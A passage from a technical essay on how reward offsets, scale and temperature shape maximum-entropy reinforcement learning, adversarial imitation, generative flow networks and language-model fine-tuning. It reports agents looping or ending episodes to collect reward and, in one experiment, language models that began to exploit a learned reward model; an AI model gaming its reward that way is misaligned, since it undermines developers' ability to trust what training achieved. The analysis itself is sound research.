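The columns show that no two of the formulas differ only by a constant, so switching between them changes the relative rewards of different steps as well as the incentive to continue.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) uses a three-state task to show how the reward −log(1 − D) can make an agent avoid finishing. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can do the same, or it can first go back from state 2 to state 1 and repeat the approach. If the agent makes this loop once, an ideal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back. The rewards,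 in natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.10 and 0.

With γ = 0.99, the return is 1.78 for the expert's trajectory and 2.44 for the loop. The step back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect 0.69 a second time. With these rewards, the expert's trajectory is better only if γ is below about 0.73. The reward log D would prevent the loop, because log 0 is minus infinity, but it causes the opposite problem in tasks where the expert tries to keep the episode going.

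The incentive to survive can raise an agent's score even without imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a discriminator that had learned nothing and returned 0.5 for every step, so the reward was always 0.69. The agent scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioral cloning, which directly copies the expert's actions, achieved. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the expert.

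They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People had recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no special treatment of episode endings, the agent failed completely. These experiments used an ordinary reward maximizer, so the problem does not depend on an entropy bonus or on sampling from a posterior.

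### Learning what the end is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state. They add a marker to the state description that shows whether the episode has ended, and they append an absorbing step to the recorded trajectories of both the expert and the agent. The discriminator can then judge whether being in the absorbing state is typical of the expert. The last step's return becomes

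r(last step) + γr(absorbing)/(1 − γ)

A constant added to the reward formula now also applies in the absorbing state, which makes it harmless. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

With γ = 0.99, the method weights the absorbing state's reward 99 times as heavily as the last step's reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found that adding the whole sum of absorbing-state rewards at once was much less stable than letting the critic learn the absorbing state's value gradually.

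Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) point out in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that success and failure share the same large term because all endings lead to the same absorbing state. If most of the return comes from that term, the agent may learn to end the episode without learning how the expert ends it. They propose the neutral reward log D − log(1 − D), which needs no absorbing state.

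The argument assumes an idealized discriminator that recognizes every expert action. Suppose the reward is R for an expert action and 0 for any other, and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns R, while alternating forever between a wrong action and an expert one earns γR/(1 − γ²), or about 50R when γ = 0.99. With the neutral reward, a wrong action gives −R instead of 0, and alternating earns about −0.5R, so the agent prefers to finish. Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse than following the expert to the goal.

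Jena and colleagues ran tests in five small grid worlds, with three seeds and 20 trajectories per seed. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or a pool of lava ends the episode.

| Reward | Empty room | GoToDoor | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
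| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing reward | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The success rates are strong evidence that the always-positive reward fails when the task is to finish. The constant negative reward solves the empty room without any imitation, because reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. The evidence that the neutral reward is better than log D is weaker, because the gaps are small for a sample of 60 trajectories from three training runs. The comparison with the learned absorbing reward is also imperfect, because Jena and colleagues tested their own version with a different training algorithm.

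### Neutral in formula, negative in training

The argument for neutral rewards assumes that the agent can always take expert actions. At the start of training it can't, so the discriminator easily tells its actions from the expert's. D is then below 0.5 on most of the agent's steps, which makes the reward negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already noted that agents trained with this formula often end episodes early to avoid further penalties.

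*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a traffic simulator, where a vehicle's episode ends if it crashes or leaves the road. An earlier method added 5 to every neutral reward to make survival worthwhile, but the effect of that constant depends on the discriminator. If the average reward is −2, adding 5 leaves an incentive of 3 per step to keep driving. With a stronger discriminator and an average of −4, the incentive is only 1, so improving the discriminator could make the agent crash more often.

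Konstantinidis and colleagues replace the constant with a target average minus the current average, recalculated each training round. This resembles SACZero's moving average, except that the engineer can choose a positive target. A survival offset can change the optimal behavior with respect to the discriminator, although they describe it as leaving that behavior unchanged. An offset strong enough to stop an agent from ending its episodes can also stop it from reaching a goal that ends them. The risk is small in this simulator because episodes end when the agent collides or leaves the road, which it should avoid anyway.

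Another safeguard is a fixed episode length. Chirra and colleagues use episodes of 1,000 steps for their simulated robots, in line with earlier imitation research. They do not fix the length for a set of simplified arcade games, because doing so significantly reduced performance. In their main experiment, a language model proposes new reward formulas, and they score each one by how closely the trained agent's behavior matches the expert's. This score also penalizes formulas that lead the agent to match the expert's individual steps but stop too early or too late.

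A different error arises when a method normalizes probabilities over the future. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a critic to recognize which goal states follow an action. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows that this critic overestimates dangerous actions if failure ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads to failure after ten steps keeps only about 10 per cent of the discounted weight of an endless future. If the method rescales that 10 per cent to 100, the comparison between actions no longer reflects the lost future. The paper corrects the policy's objective by adding the logarithm of the surviving weight, which is about −2.3 here and zero for an action that never leads to failure. With this correction, agents survived more often and reached more goals in navigation and locomotion tasks.

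### More paths to the same object

Episode length is not the only feature of a trajectory that an entropy bonus can favor. Some agents build an object step by step, such as a molecule from fragments, and only the finished object matters. The aim is to sample each object x with probability proportional to exp(R(x)/α), where R(x) is its total reward. A maximum-entropy policy instead gives that weight to every path. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, a thesis on models that build objects in this way, writes the result as

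p(x) ∝ n(x) exp(R(x)/α)

where n(x) is the number of paths that lead to x.

Deleu's example has three possible molecules, and the middle one can be built in two ways. If all three have the same reward, the middle one should have probability 1/3 but gets 1/2. The imbalance grows quickly with size. If an object's parts are distinct and can be added in any order, an object with five parts can be built in 120 ways and one with three parts in 6. At equal reward, the larger object is 20 times as likely.

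A divergence penalty doesn't fix this. Every choice in the example has two options, so the uniform action prior gives each of the four paths a weight of 1/4, and the middle molecule still gets 1/2. An ordinary maximizer is unaffected because it compares the rewards of objects, not the number of ways to build them.

Deleu corrects the bias by changing the reward along the path. For every partly built object s′, choose a backward distribution P_B(s | s′) over the objects s from which it could have come. Then add

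α log P_B(s | s′)

to the reward of each building step. At temperature α, this multiplies a path's weight by the product of its backward probabilities. For any finished object, those products sum to one over all the paths that lead to it, because together they describe every way of taking the object apart. The total weight of x is therefore exp(R(x)/α), whatever the number of paths.

Any backward distribution that covers the possible predecessors works. A uniform one gives the middle molecule's two predecessors a probability of 1/2 each, so its two paths count as one. Another option is n(s)/n(s′), where n(s) is the number of paths from the start to the partial object s. The factors then cancel along the path and leave 1/n(x), so the correction subtracts α log n(x) from the return. If there is only one way to build each object, for example because the parts must go in a fixed order, every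 backward probability is one and no correction is needed.

Generative flow networks reach the same distribution by treating probability as a flow that splits and merges on its way to the finished objects. Deleu proves that, for a fixed backward distribution, several of their training objectives equal those of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with the corrected reward, up to a factor of α².

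The correction contains the temperature α, so it doesn't scale with the original reward. Suppose the three molecules all have a reward of zero, and someone doubles the corrected rewards without changing α. Each path to the middle molecule then has a weight of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the three probabilities become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. To double the reward without bringing back a bias from the number of paths, the analyst has to double R(x) alone and then add the original correction.

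## Setting the scale of the reward

Doubling the corrected rewards in the molecule example changed what the agent built because the temperature stayed the same. An ordinary maximizer would have behaved as before. Offsets matter mainly when episodes differ in length, but under the exponential likelihood a change of scale matters in almost any task where choices lead to different returns.

### Why scale does not cancel

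As in the earlier comparison of four likelihoods, multiplying every reward by k raises the odds under the exponential to the power k. For two trajectories with the same prior probability, returns R₁ and R₂ and a temperature of α, the new odds are

exp(k(R₁ − R₂)/α) = (original odds)^k

Multiplying the rewards by k raises the likelihood ratio to the power k but leaves the prior odds unchanged. Normalization can't undo this, because it divides both weights by the same number. Dividing the temperature by k instead would have the same effect, so the analyst only has to choose the reward scale relative to the temperature.

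If the returns differ by 1 at a temperature of one, the better trajectory has a probability of 0.731. Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers this to 0.525, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 0.99995.

As k approaches zero, every likelihood approaches one. Learning that all steps were optimal then gives the agent no information, so it follows the action prior. With an entropy bonus in place of an explicit prior, the agent instead maximizes the total entropy of its action choices. As k grows, fixed-dynamics inference approaches ordinary reward maximization. Exact conditioning has a different limit when the environment is random, because it increasingly assumes that random outcomes will be favorable.

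*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that, in a single choice, options with equal rewards keep their prior proportions at any reward scale, even as the temperature approaches zero. An ordinary maximizer could pick any of the tied options.

### When scale changes the preferred action

In a single decision with a uniform action prior, the scale of the reward affects how often the agent takes the best action but never which action is most probable. When there are several steps, the scale can also change which action is most probable.

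Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then opens one of ten doors. In the left room, one door gives a reward of 3 and the other nine give 0. In the right room, every door gives 2. An ordinary maximizer goes left and opens the best door. With a uniform prior and a temperature of one, the weight of a room is the sum of exp(k × reward) over its doors:

left: exp(3k) + 9

right: 10 exp(2k)

| Reward multiplier k | Probability of going left |
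|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.94 |

The agent prefers the right room until k reaches about 2.29, and the left room after that. When k is small, a room is worth roughly its average reward, which is 0.3 on the left and 2 on the right. When k is large, a room is worth roughly its best reward. For values in between, the agent weighs the extra reward behind the best door against the precision it would need to choose that door every time. Scaling therefore doesn't meet even the weaker standard, which only requires the top-ranked action in each state to stay the same.

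Both rooms have ten doors, so replacing the entropy bonus with a divergence penalty changes nothing. The choice between exact conditioning and fixed-dynamics inference also makes no difference, because the environment is deterministic.

### A task built to mislead the agent

Ruipeng Zhang, Ya-Chien Chang and Sicun Gao use a similar example in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. Each action is a number from −1 to 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions in the middle tenth of the range earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best plan is to go to the good state and choose an action in the middle tenth.

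With a temperature of one and γ = 0.99, the maximum-entropy value of heading for the good state is −0.603, against −0.304 for the bad one, so the agent should choose the good state only 43 per cent of the time. Halving the rewards lowers this to 22 per cent, and doubling them raises it to 84 per cent. The agent starts to prefer the good state when the rewards are multiplied by about 1.15. In practice the result was more extreme. Soft actor-critic, the maximum-entropy algorithm from the previous section, used a policy with a single peak, which settled in the middle of the wrong half. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy term, found the right half.

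They then generalize the example to any task with continuous actions. The designer picks a target state and inserts a new state on the way to each state that can follow it. One part of the new state's action range leads on to the original next state. The other part ends the episode with a reward that the designer chooses. If continuing is worth Q₁ and ending is worth Q₂, the new state has a maximum-entropy value of

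α log(|A₁| exp(Q₁/α) + |A₂| exp(Q₂/α))

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the sizes of the two parts. For an ordinary maximizer, its value is just the larger of Q₁ and Q₂. As long as continuing is better, the ordinary value doesn't depend on the sizes or on the reward for ending. A small extra reward for continuing, equal to 1 − γ times the next state's value, makes up for the discount on the added step.

The designer can therefore adjust the maximum-entropy values without changing the ordinary ones. To make the agent follow some policy π at the target state, the designer gives each action a value of α log π(a | s) plus a constant, chosen to keep the target state's own value the same so that behavior elsewhere doesn't change. Repeating this at every state produces a task in which the maximum-entropy policy gets as little reward as the worst policy in the original task, even though the ordinary optimum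 is as good as before.

This result concerns the objective itself, so more data or better optimization would not help. For any given temperature, a designer can build a task that misleads the agent. But in any one of these tasks, a large enough reward scale brings the agent's policy close to the ordinary optimum.

In experiments on six control tasks, soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. In the quadrotor task, soft actor-critic learned to fly when the agent controlled only thrust and pitch, but failed when the agent had to set the speed of each rotor.

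PPO and soft actor-critic differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause. Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with the two critics described earlier, in which the policy followed the critic without entropy wherever the two disagreed strongly. This mostly corrected the behavior in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. Reward scale may still explain part of the failure, because the main runs used a temperature of 0.2 in tasks whose rewards ranged from small distance penalties to a bonus of 500. Automatic temperature tuning helped in some of the three difficult tasks, but soft actor-critic still did not overtake PPO.

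### Choosing a temperature in an unknown environment

So far the agent has known its rewards or had time to learn them. When it still has to find out which actions are good, the temperature also controls exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the temperature controls exploration badly.

Their simplest problem has N actions, and the agent plays it repeatedly. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The rest give slightly less than 1. The agent should try action 2 at once, because a single try reveals its reward. But under control as inference, the agent's choice depends only on expected reward, which is zero for action 2. With ten actions and a temperature of 0.2, the agent tries action 2 about once in 1,330 rounds. At a very high temperature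 it tries action 2 once in ten rounds, but it keeps choosing at random even after it has learned action 2's reward.

Performance is measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. The best possible strategy has an expected regret of 1.5. O'Donoghue and colleagues test the version of control as inference called soft Q-learning. Its regret grows in proportion to N at the best fixed temperature and typically exponentially at others.

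Their alternative, K-learning, averages exp(reward/α) over the agent's uncertainty, which gives a bonus to actions that might turn out well. It also recalculates the temperature as the agent learns, by choosing the α that minimizes

α log Σ_a E[exp(reward of a/α)]

In the example, this gives a temperature of about 0.098 at first, and the agent tries action 2 with probability 0.94. Once it has tried action 2, nothing is uncertain, and the temperature drops to zero. K-learning's regret is at most 2.2.

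The rule also makes the policy independent of the reward's scale. If every reward is k times as large, the expression at a temperature of kα is k times its old value at α. The minimum therefore moves from α to kα, and the policy stays the same. In their neural-network experiments, however, O'Donoghue and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.01 for both methods. They chose soft Q-learning's temperature for a hard exploration task, and they attribute its excess random actions on simpler tasks to that temperature.

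Melih Kandemir and Mustafa Mert Çelikok prove a more general result in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*. Suppose an agent's estimated values lie between 0 and B, and it chooses among A actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/α). Then it takes every action with probability at least exp(−B/α)/A, however much it has learned. If the best first action always beats the others by at least Δ, the expected regret over K episodes is at least

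KΔ exp(−B/α)/A

For two actions, B = 1, Δ = 0.5 and a temperature of 0.2, this is about 1,700 over a million episodes. A larger reward scale reduces the loss per episode, but regret still grows in proportion to K at any fixed temperature.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. Kandemir and Çelikok show that a greedy version of control as inference can get unlucky results early on and then never try the best action again. In one problem with four states and two actions, this happens with probability at least 1/24, so expected regret is again proportional to K. An agent that must learn its environment needs something besides randomness to make it explore, and its temperature has to fall as it learns.

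### Tuning the scale by hand

In the original version of soft actor-critic, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (*Soft Actor-Critic*, 2018) fixed the temperature at one and left the user to choose a multiplier for the reward. They tried several multipliers on a simulated four-legged robot. With a small one, the reward had little effect on the policy, which stayed nearly uniform. With a large one, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution. They reported that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task.

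In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) got good results on standard simulated robots with reward multipliers between about 1 and 10. A simulation of the Minitaur, a real four-legged robot, needed a multiplier roughly 100 times as large.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the scale of the reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but it often affects training, because larger rewards produce larger errors and larger updates to the network. Someone who sees performance change after rescaling the reward should therefore check whether the optimal policy changed or only became harder to reach.

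### Fixing the entropy instead

The Minitaur team solved this by letting the user specify how random the policy should be. Their algorithm maximizes expected return while keeping the policy's average entropy at or above a target H. The temperature becomes the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, so it rises when entropy is below the target and falls when entropy is above it.

This restores invariance to scale. Multiplying every reward by k > 0 multiplies each policy's expected return by k, so the policies keep their order. The condition doesn't mention reward, so the same policies satisfy it. The best permitted policy is therefore the same as before. To see what happens to the temperature, write the quantity that the algorithm optimizes with the new rewards and a temperature of kα:

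k × E[return] + kα(entropy − H) = k × (E[return] + α(entropy − H))

The right side is k times the original quantity, so the policy that was optimal at temperature α is now optimal at kα. The ratio of reward to temperature is unchanged.

In the earlier example with returns of −1 and −2, doubling the rewards raised the better trajectory's probability from 0.73 to 0.88 and lowered the entropy of the choice from 0.58 to 0.37. With a target entropy of 0.58, the temperature rises from 1 to 2 and the probability returns to 0.73.

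The proof concerns the policy at the end of training. If the reward becomes 100 times as large and the starting temperature stays the same, the algorithm needs time to adjust the temperature, and the agent behaves differently in the meantime.

An entropy target doesn't correct for offsets, because changing the temperature can't remove the incentive to take more or fewer steps. In the two-route choice, the original returns of 5 and 0 gave the long route a probability of 0.993. Suppose the target holds the entropy of this choice at its original level. Subtracting 1 from every reward then has no effect on the probabilities, because the temperature falls from 1 to 0.2 as the difference between the returns shrinks from 5 to 1. Subtracting 2 makes the short route better by 3, and the agent takes that route with probability 0.993. With the target, the agent therefore switches routes suddenly as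 the offset grows, as an ordinary maximizer would, instead of shifting gradually as it does at a fixed temperature.

The user still has to choose the target. Haarnoja and colleagues used −1 per action dimension throughout, and roughly the same range of targets worked on the standard robots and the Minitaur. This target depends on the units of the actions because the entropy of continuous actions does. In the two-room example, each target for the entropy of the whole trajectory corresponds to one value of k, so a user who asks for too much randomness sends the agent to the wrong room. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) describes the same dilemma during training, where a high target keeps the policy close to random and a low one makes it deterministic too early. The paper proposes lowering the target as training goes on.

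### Limiting updates and normalizing returns

Another approach is to limit how far the policy can move in one update. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most ε. For a single decision, the answer is

new policy ∝ old policy × exp(Q/η)

where η is whatever temperature makes the divergence equal to ε. The proof for entropy targets carries over. If every Q is k times as large, so is η, and the whole sequence of policies stays the same. Unlike a fixed entropy target, this limit does not stop the policy from eventually becoming deterministic, because each update starts from the previous one.

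A fixed penalty on the divergence does not have this invariance. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* considers repeated rounds in which each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. After m rounds with the same penalty, the policy is the same as after one round with the penalty divided by m. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as one round with the reward multiplied by ten, so stopping early implicitly sets the scale of the reward.

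The analyst can also normalize the returns by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Multiplying every return by the same positive factor, or adding the same constant to every return, then has no effect. But the standard deviation depends on which trajectories the agent collected, so the effective temperature changes as the policy does. Adding a constant to the reward at each step still matters if episodes differ in length, because it changes the differences between returns.

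| Method | Multiply every reward by k | Add a whole-return constant | Add an offset when lengths differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | Changes the policy | No effect | Changes the policy |
| Fixed divergence penalty per update | Changes the speed | No effect | Changes the policy |
| Entropy target | No effect | No effect | Can change the policy |
| Divergence limit per update | No effect | No effect | Can change the policy |
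| Normalized returns | No effect | No effect | Can change the policy |

### Scale in language-model fine-tuning

Developers of language models face the same choice when they fine-tune a model with a reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The usual objective is the expected reward minus α times the divergence from a reference model, which is normally the model before this stage of training. For a prompt x and an answer y, the ideal policy is

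π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/α)

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential as a likelihood. This update is the formula for a single decision, where the whole answer is the action and the reference model is the action prior.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect, because the constant cancels out, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. But adding a constant for each token (a word or piece of a word) favors longer or shorter answers, depending on its sign, just as an offset favors one of the two routes.

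The scale of the reward doesn't cancel, and here it can change which answer is most probable even in a single decision, because the prior isn't uniform. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer, with reward 0, 90 per cent of the time and a good answer, with reward 1, 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the good answer's probability rises only to 23 per cent. At a temperature of 0.1, it rises to 99.96 per cent. The good answer becomes more probable than the bad one when the reward difference divided by the temperature exceeds log 9, or about 2.2.

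The reward's scale can change by accident. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training on samples that favor rewarded answers without correcting for the selection. In the simplest case, this multiplies the reward by a constant but leaves the divergence penalty unchanged. When the constant was above one, the original objective peaked after about 70 training steps and then fell. When it was below one, training levelled off at a much lower reward. Changing the learning rate can't undo either effect, because the optimum has moved.

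A low temperature can also reduce variety, because it magnifies small differences in reward. At a temperature of 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Two correct answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions at any temperature, so an answer that was rare in the reference model remains rare among the correct ones. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of diversity, whatever algorithm optimizes it. They propose rescaling the rewards so that all high-reward regions keep substantial probability.

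Training can add to this loss when the model cannot represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests simple models that predict each symbol from the one before it. At a temperature of 0.02, 99.6 per cent of their outputs were valid on average, but the outputs had become much less varied than the target distribution. Other models of the same type came much closer to that target.

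*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that sweeping the temperature gives the best available trade-offs between reward and divergence. Developers can therefore set a limit on divergence and let it determine the temperature, which is how *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) defines its ideal policy. A fixed limit makes the policy invariant to the reward's scale again, for the same reason that an entropy target does.

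The same paper compares this policy with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so applying a strictly increasing function to them doesn't change which answer it keeps. The two methods agree exactly when the rewards have a particular exponential distribution. In other words, best-of-n behaves like the exponential formula with the logarithm of an answer's percentile rank as the reward and n − 1 as the scale.

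### Replacing the reference model with entropy

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, removed the reference model by replacing the divergence penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the ideal policy proportional to exp(r/α) alone. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used another language model to judge the summaries.

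At a learning rate that suited the usual method, every model soon began to exploit the learned reward, regardless of the size of the entropy bonus. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at a twentieth of the original rate. That model trained stably at the original rate with a divergence penalty. Entropy tended to rise in the runs that went wrong, so the bonus was not restraining them. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between model sizes are hard to interpret, but the failures at the higher learning rate were consistent.

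The size of the action space helps explain why no temperature works well. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about e^541 possible 50-token answers, and almost all of them are gibberish. At a temperature of 0.1, a single good answer would need a reward advantage of 54 to outweigh all the others combined. Çağatan and Akgün divide the entropy term by the length of the answer so that the model can't get a larger bonus by writing more. For a 50-token answer, that cuts the temperature by a factor of 50 and the advantage needed to about 1.1. But at such a low temperature, little keeps the model near text on which the learned reward is reliable. A reference model rules out most gibberish in advance, so the temperature doesn't need to be so low.

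Entropy regularization works better when the model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a successful method of this kind, follows from the maximum-entropy objective once its designers' adjustments for answer length and a minimum margin are added. SimPO starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer one answer to another are the exponential of the difference in reward. Here too, a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels. The scale of the reward has a definite meaning, since a difference of 1 means odds of 2.72 to 1. But it measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, which need not match how much better that answer is.

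### What normalizing each prompt discards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method for reasoning models, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting the average sets the additive constant, while dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective temperature. If the objective contains a divergence penalty with temperature α, the effective temperature for the original rewards is α times the standard deviation, so it differs between prompts.

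*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that any multiplier shared by all answers to a prompt cancels in the division. A developer therefore cannot emphasize some prompts by multiplying their rewards. Subtracting the average without dividing preserves the multiplier.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the division has a predictable effect. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO values a small improvement in p at

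1/√(p(1 − p))

This is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 per cent of the time. Without the division, an improvement has the same value at every p. Both versions reach their maximum when the model solves every prompt, but if it can't, different trade-offs between prompts can maximize them.

*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the corresponding result for the ideal policy. At high temperatures, the divergence between the initial and ideal policies is about 1/(2α²) with normalized rewards, whatever the value of p. With the original rewards, the leading term is p(1 − p)/(2α²), so the ideal policy is closer to the initial one on prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves.

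Normalization also removes information about how large the difference between rewards was. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and 1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 do. Training then treats the small difference as a clear preference, even if it is only noise in a learned reward model. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a learned model. It made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

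## Choosing the inference method when outcomes are uncertain

When every action has a known result, as in most of the examples so far, exact conditioning and fixed-dynamics inference give the same policy. The two methods differ once chance affects the outcome. Fixed-dynamics inference averages the returns that an action might lead to, while exact conditioning averages their exponentials.

### Exponential utility

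Under exact conditioning, the weight of an action a is

E[exp(return) | a]

The average covers chance events and the agent's later actions, which follow the action prior. This is an expected utility, with the exponential function giving the utility of each return. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, are the classical source for such preferences in sequential problems. They maximize the certain equivalent, which is the guaranteed return that an agent values as much as an uncertain one. If k is the reward scale and the temperature is one, the certain equivalent in the original units is

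(1/k) log E[exp(k × return)]

A positive k makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative k makes it risk-averse. Scale and temperature are both positive, so exact conditioning allows only a positive k and cannot represent a risk-averse agent, such as someone who would pay for insurance.

Adding the same constant to every return still cancels out when outcomes are uncertain, because it multiplies every action's expected utility by the same factor. Rescaling the returns changes the shape of the utility function, so it can change which of two gambles ranks higher.

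According to *Constant Exchange Risk Properties*, under suitable regularity conditions, only linear and exponential utility functions give preferences that stay the same when a constant is added to the whole return. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, describe the same property in terms of wealth: with exponential utility, the premium a person attaches to a risk doesn't depend on how rich that person is.

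### A sure payment against a gamble

Suppose an agent can have a sure payoff of 1, or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's mean is 0.75, so an ordinary maximizer takes the sure payoff at any reward scale. With a uniform action prior, exact conditioning at a scale of k gives these weights:

sure payoff: exp(k)

gamble: ¼ exp(3k) + ¾

| Reward scale k | Certain equivalent of the gamble | Probability of gambling, exact conditioning | Probability of gambling, fixed-dynamics inference |
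|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 2.86 | Almost 1 | 0.08 |

At a scale of 0.1, exact conditioning narrowly favors the sure payoff. At a scale of 1, it gives the gamble a probability of 0.68. The two options tie when their weights are equal. With x = exp(k), this means x³ − 4x + 3 = 0, whose only solution above one is (√13 − 1)/2. The tie is therefore at k = log((√13 − 1)/2), or about 0.26.

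For small k, the certain equivalent is roughly the mean plus k/2 times the variance. The variance of the gamble is about 1.69, so at small scales this bonus for risk doesn't make up for the gamble's lower mean. As k grows, the certain equivalent approaches the best possible payoff of 3, however unlikely that payoff is.

Subtracting 3 from every payoff shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the gamble's probability at a scale of 1 is still 0.68.

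Fixed-dynamics inference compares 1 with 0.75 at every scale. It chooses the sure payoff with probability 0.56 at a scale of 1 and 0.92 at a scale of 10. Rescaling never changes its ranking, but it can reverse the ranking under exact conditioning, even in a single decision.

### Where the optimism comes from

Bayes' rule favors the gamble because the gamble produces more of the episodes labeled "optimal". Suppose the agent chooses each option in 500 episodes, with 3 subtracted from every payoff so that the likelihoods are valid probabilities. The sure option has a likelihood of 0.135, so about 68 of its episodes are optimal. The gamble wins in 125 episodes, all of them optimal, and about 19 of its 375 losing episodes are optimal too. The gamble therefore accounts for about 144 of the 211 or so optimal episodes, which is 68 per cent.

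Someone who kept only the optimal episodes would also see the gamble pay off 87 per cent of the time. That figure correctly describes the selected episodes, but it is misleading as a guide to the next episode, where the chance of winning is still 25 per cent.

Levine describes the optimism as an assumption that the agent has some control over the dynamics and pays a penalty for using it. The certain equivalent fits this description exactly. At a scale of 1, it is the largest value of

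E_q[return] − KL(q ‖ true probabilities)

over all distributions q of the outcome. The best q gives winning a probability of 0.87. The expected payoff is then 2.61 and the penalty 0.86, which leaves the certain equivalent of 1.75. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* write the recursion for long-run average cost in a similar way, with a choice of next-state distribution and a divergence penalty at each step.

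### Offsets in tasks that never end

In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change what an ordinary maximizer does, because every return changes by the same amount. Exact conditioning loses this invariance when the discount is modeled as a random move to the absorbing state. That state still earns zero after the change, so the constant is added only on the steps before the process reaches it.

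An agent with γ = 0.5 has two options. The first gives a reward of −1 forever, and the second gives −2 once and then −0.5 forever. The table shows the odds of the first option against the second, with a uniform action prior.

| Method | Original rewards | After subtracting 1 from every step |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning, discount as a chance of stopping | 2.32 | 2.59 |
| Fixed-dynamics inference | 1.65 | 1.65 |

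Under fixed-dynamics inference, the options are worth −2 and −2.5 before the subtraction and −4 and −4.5 after it. The difference remains 0.5, so the odds remain e^0.5.

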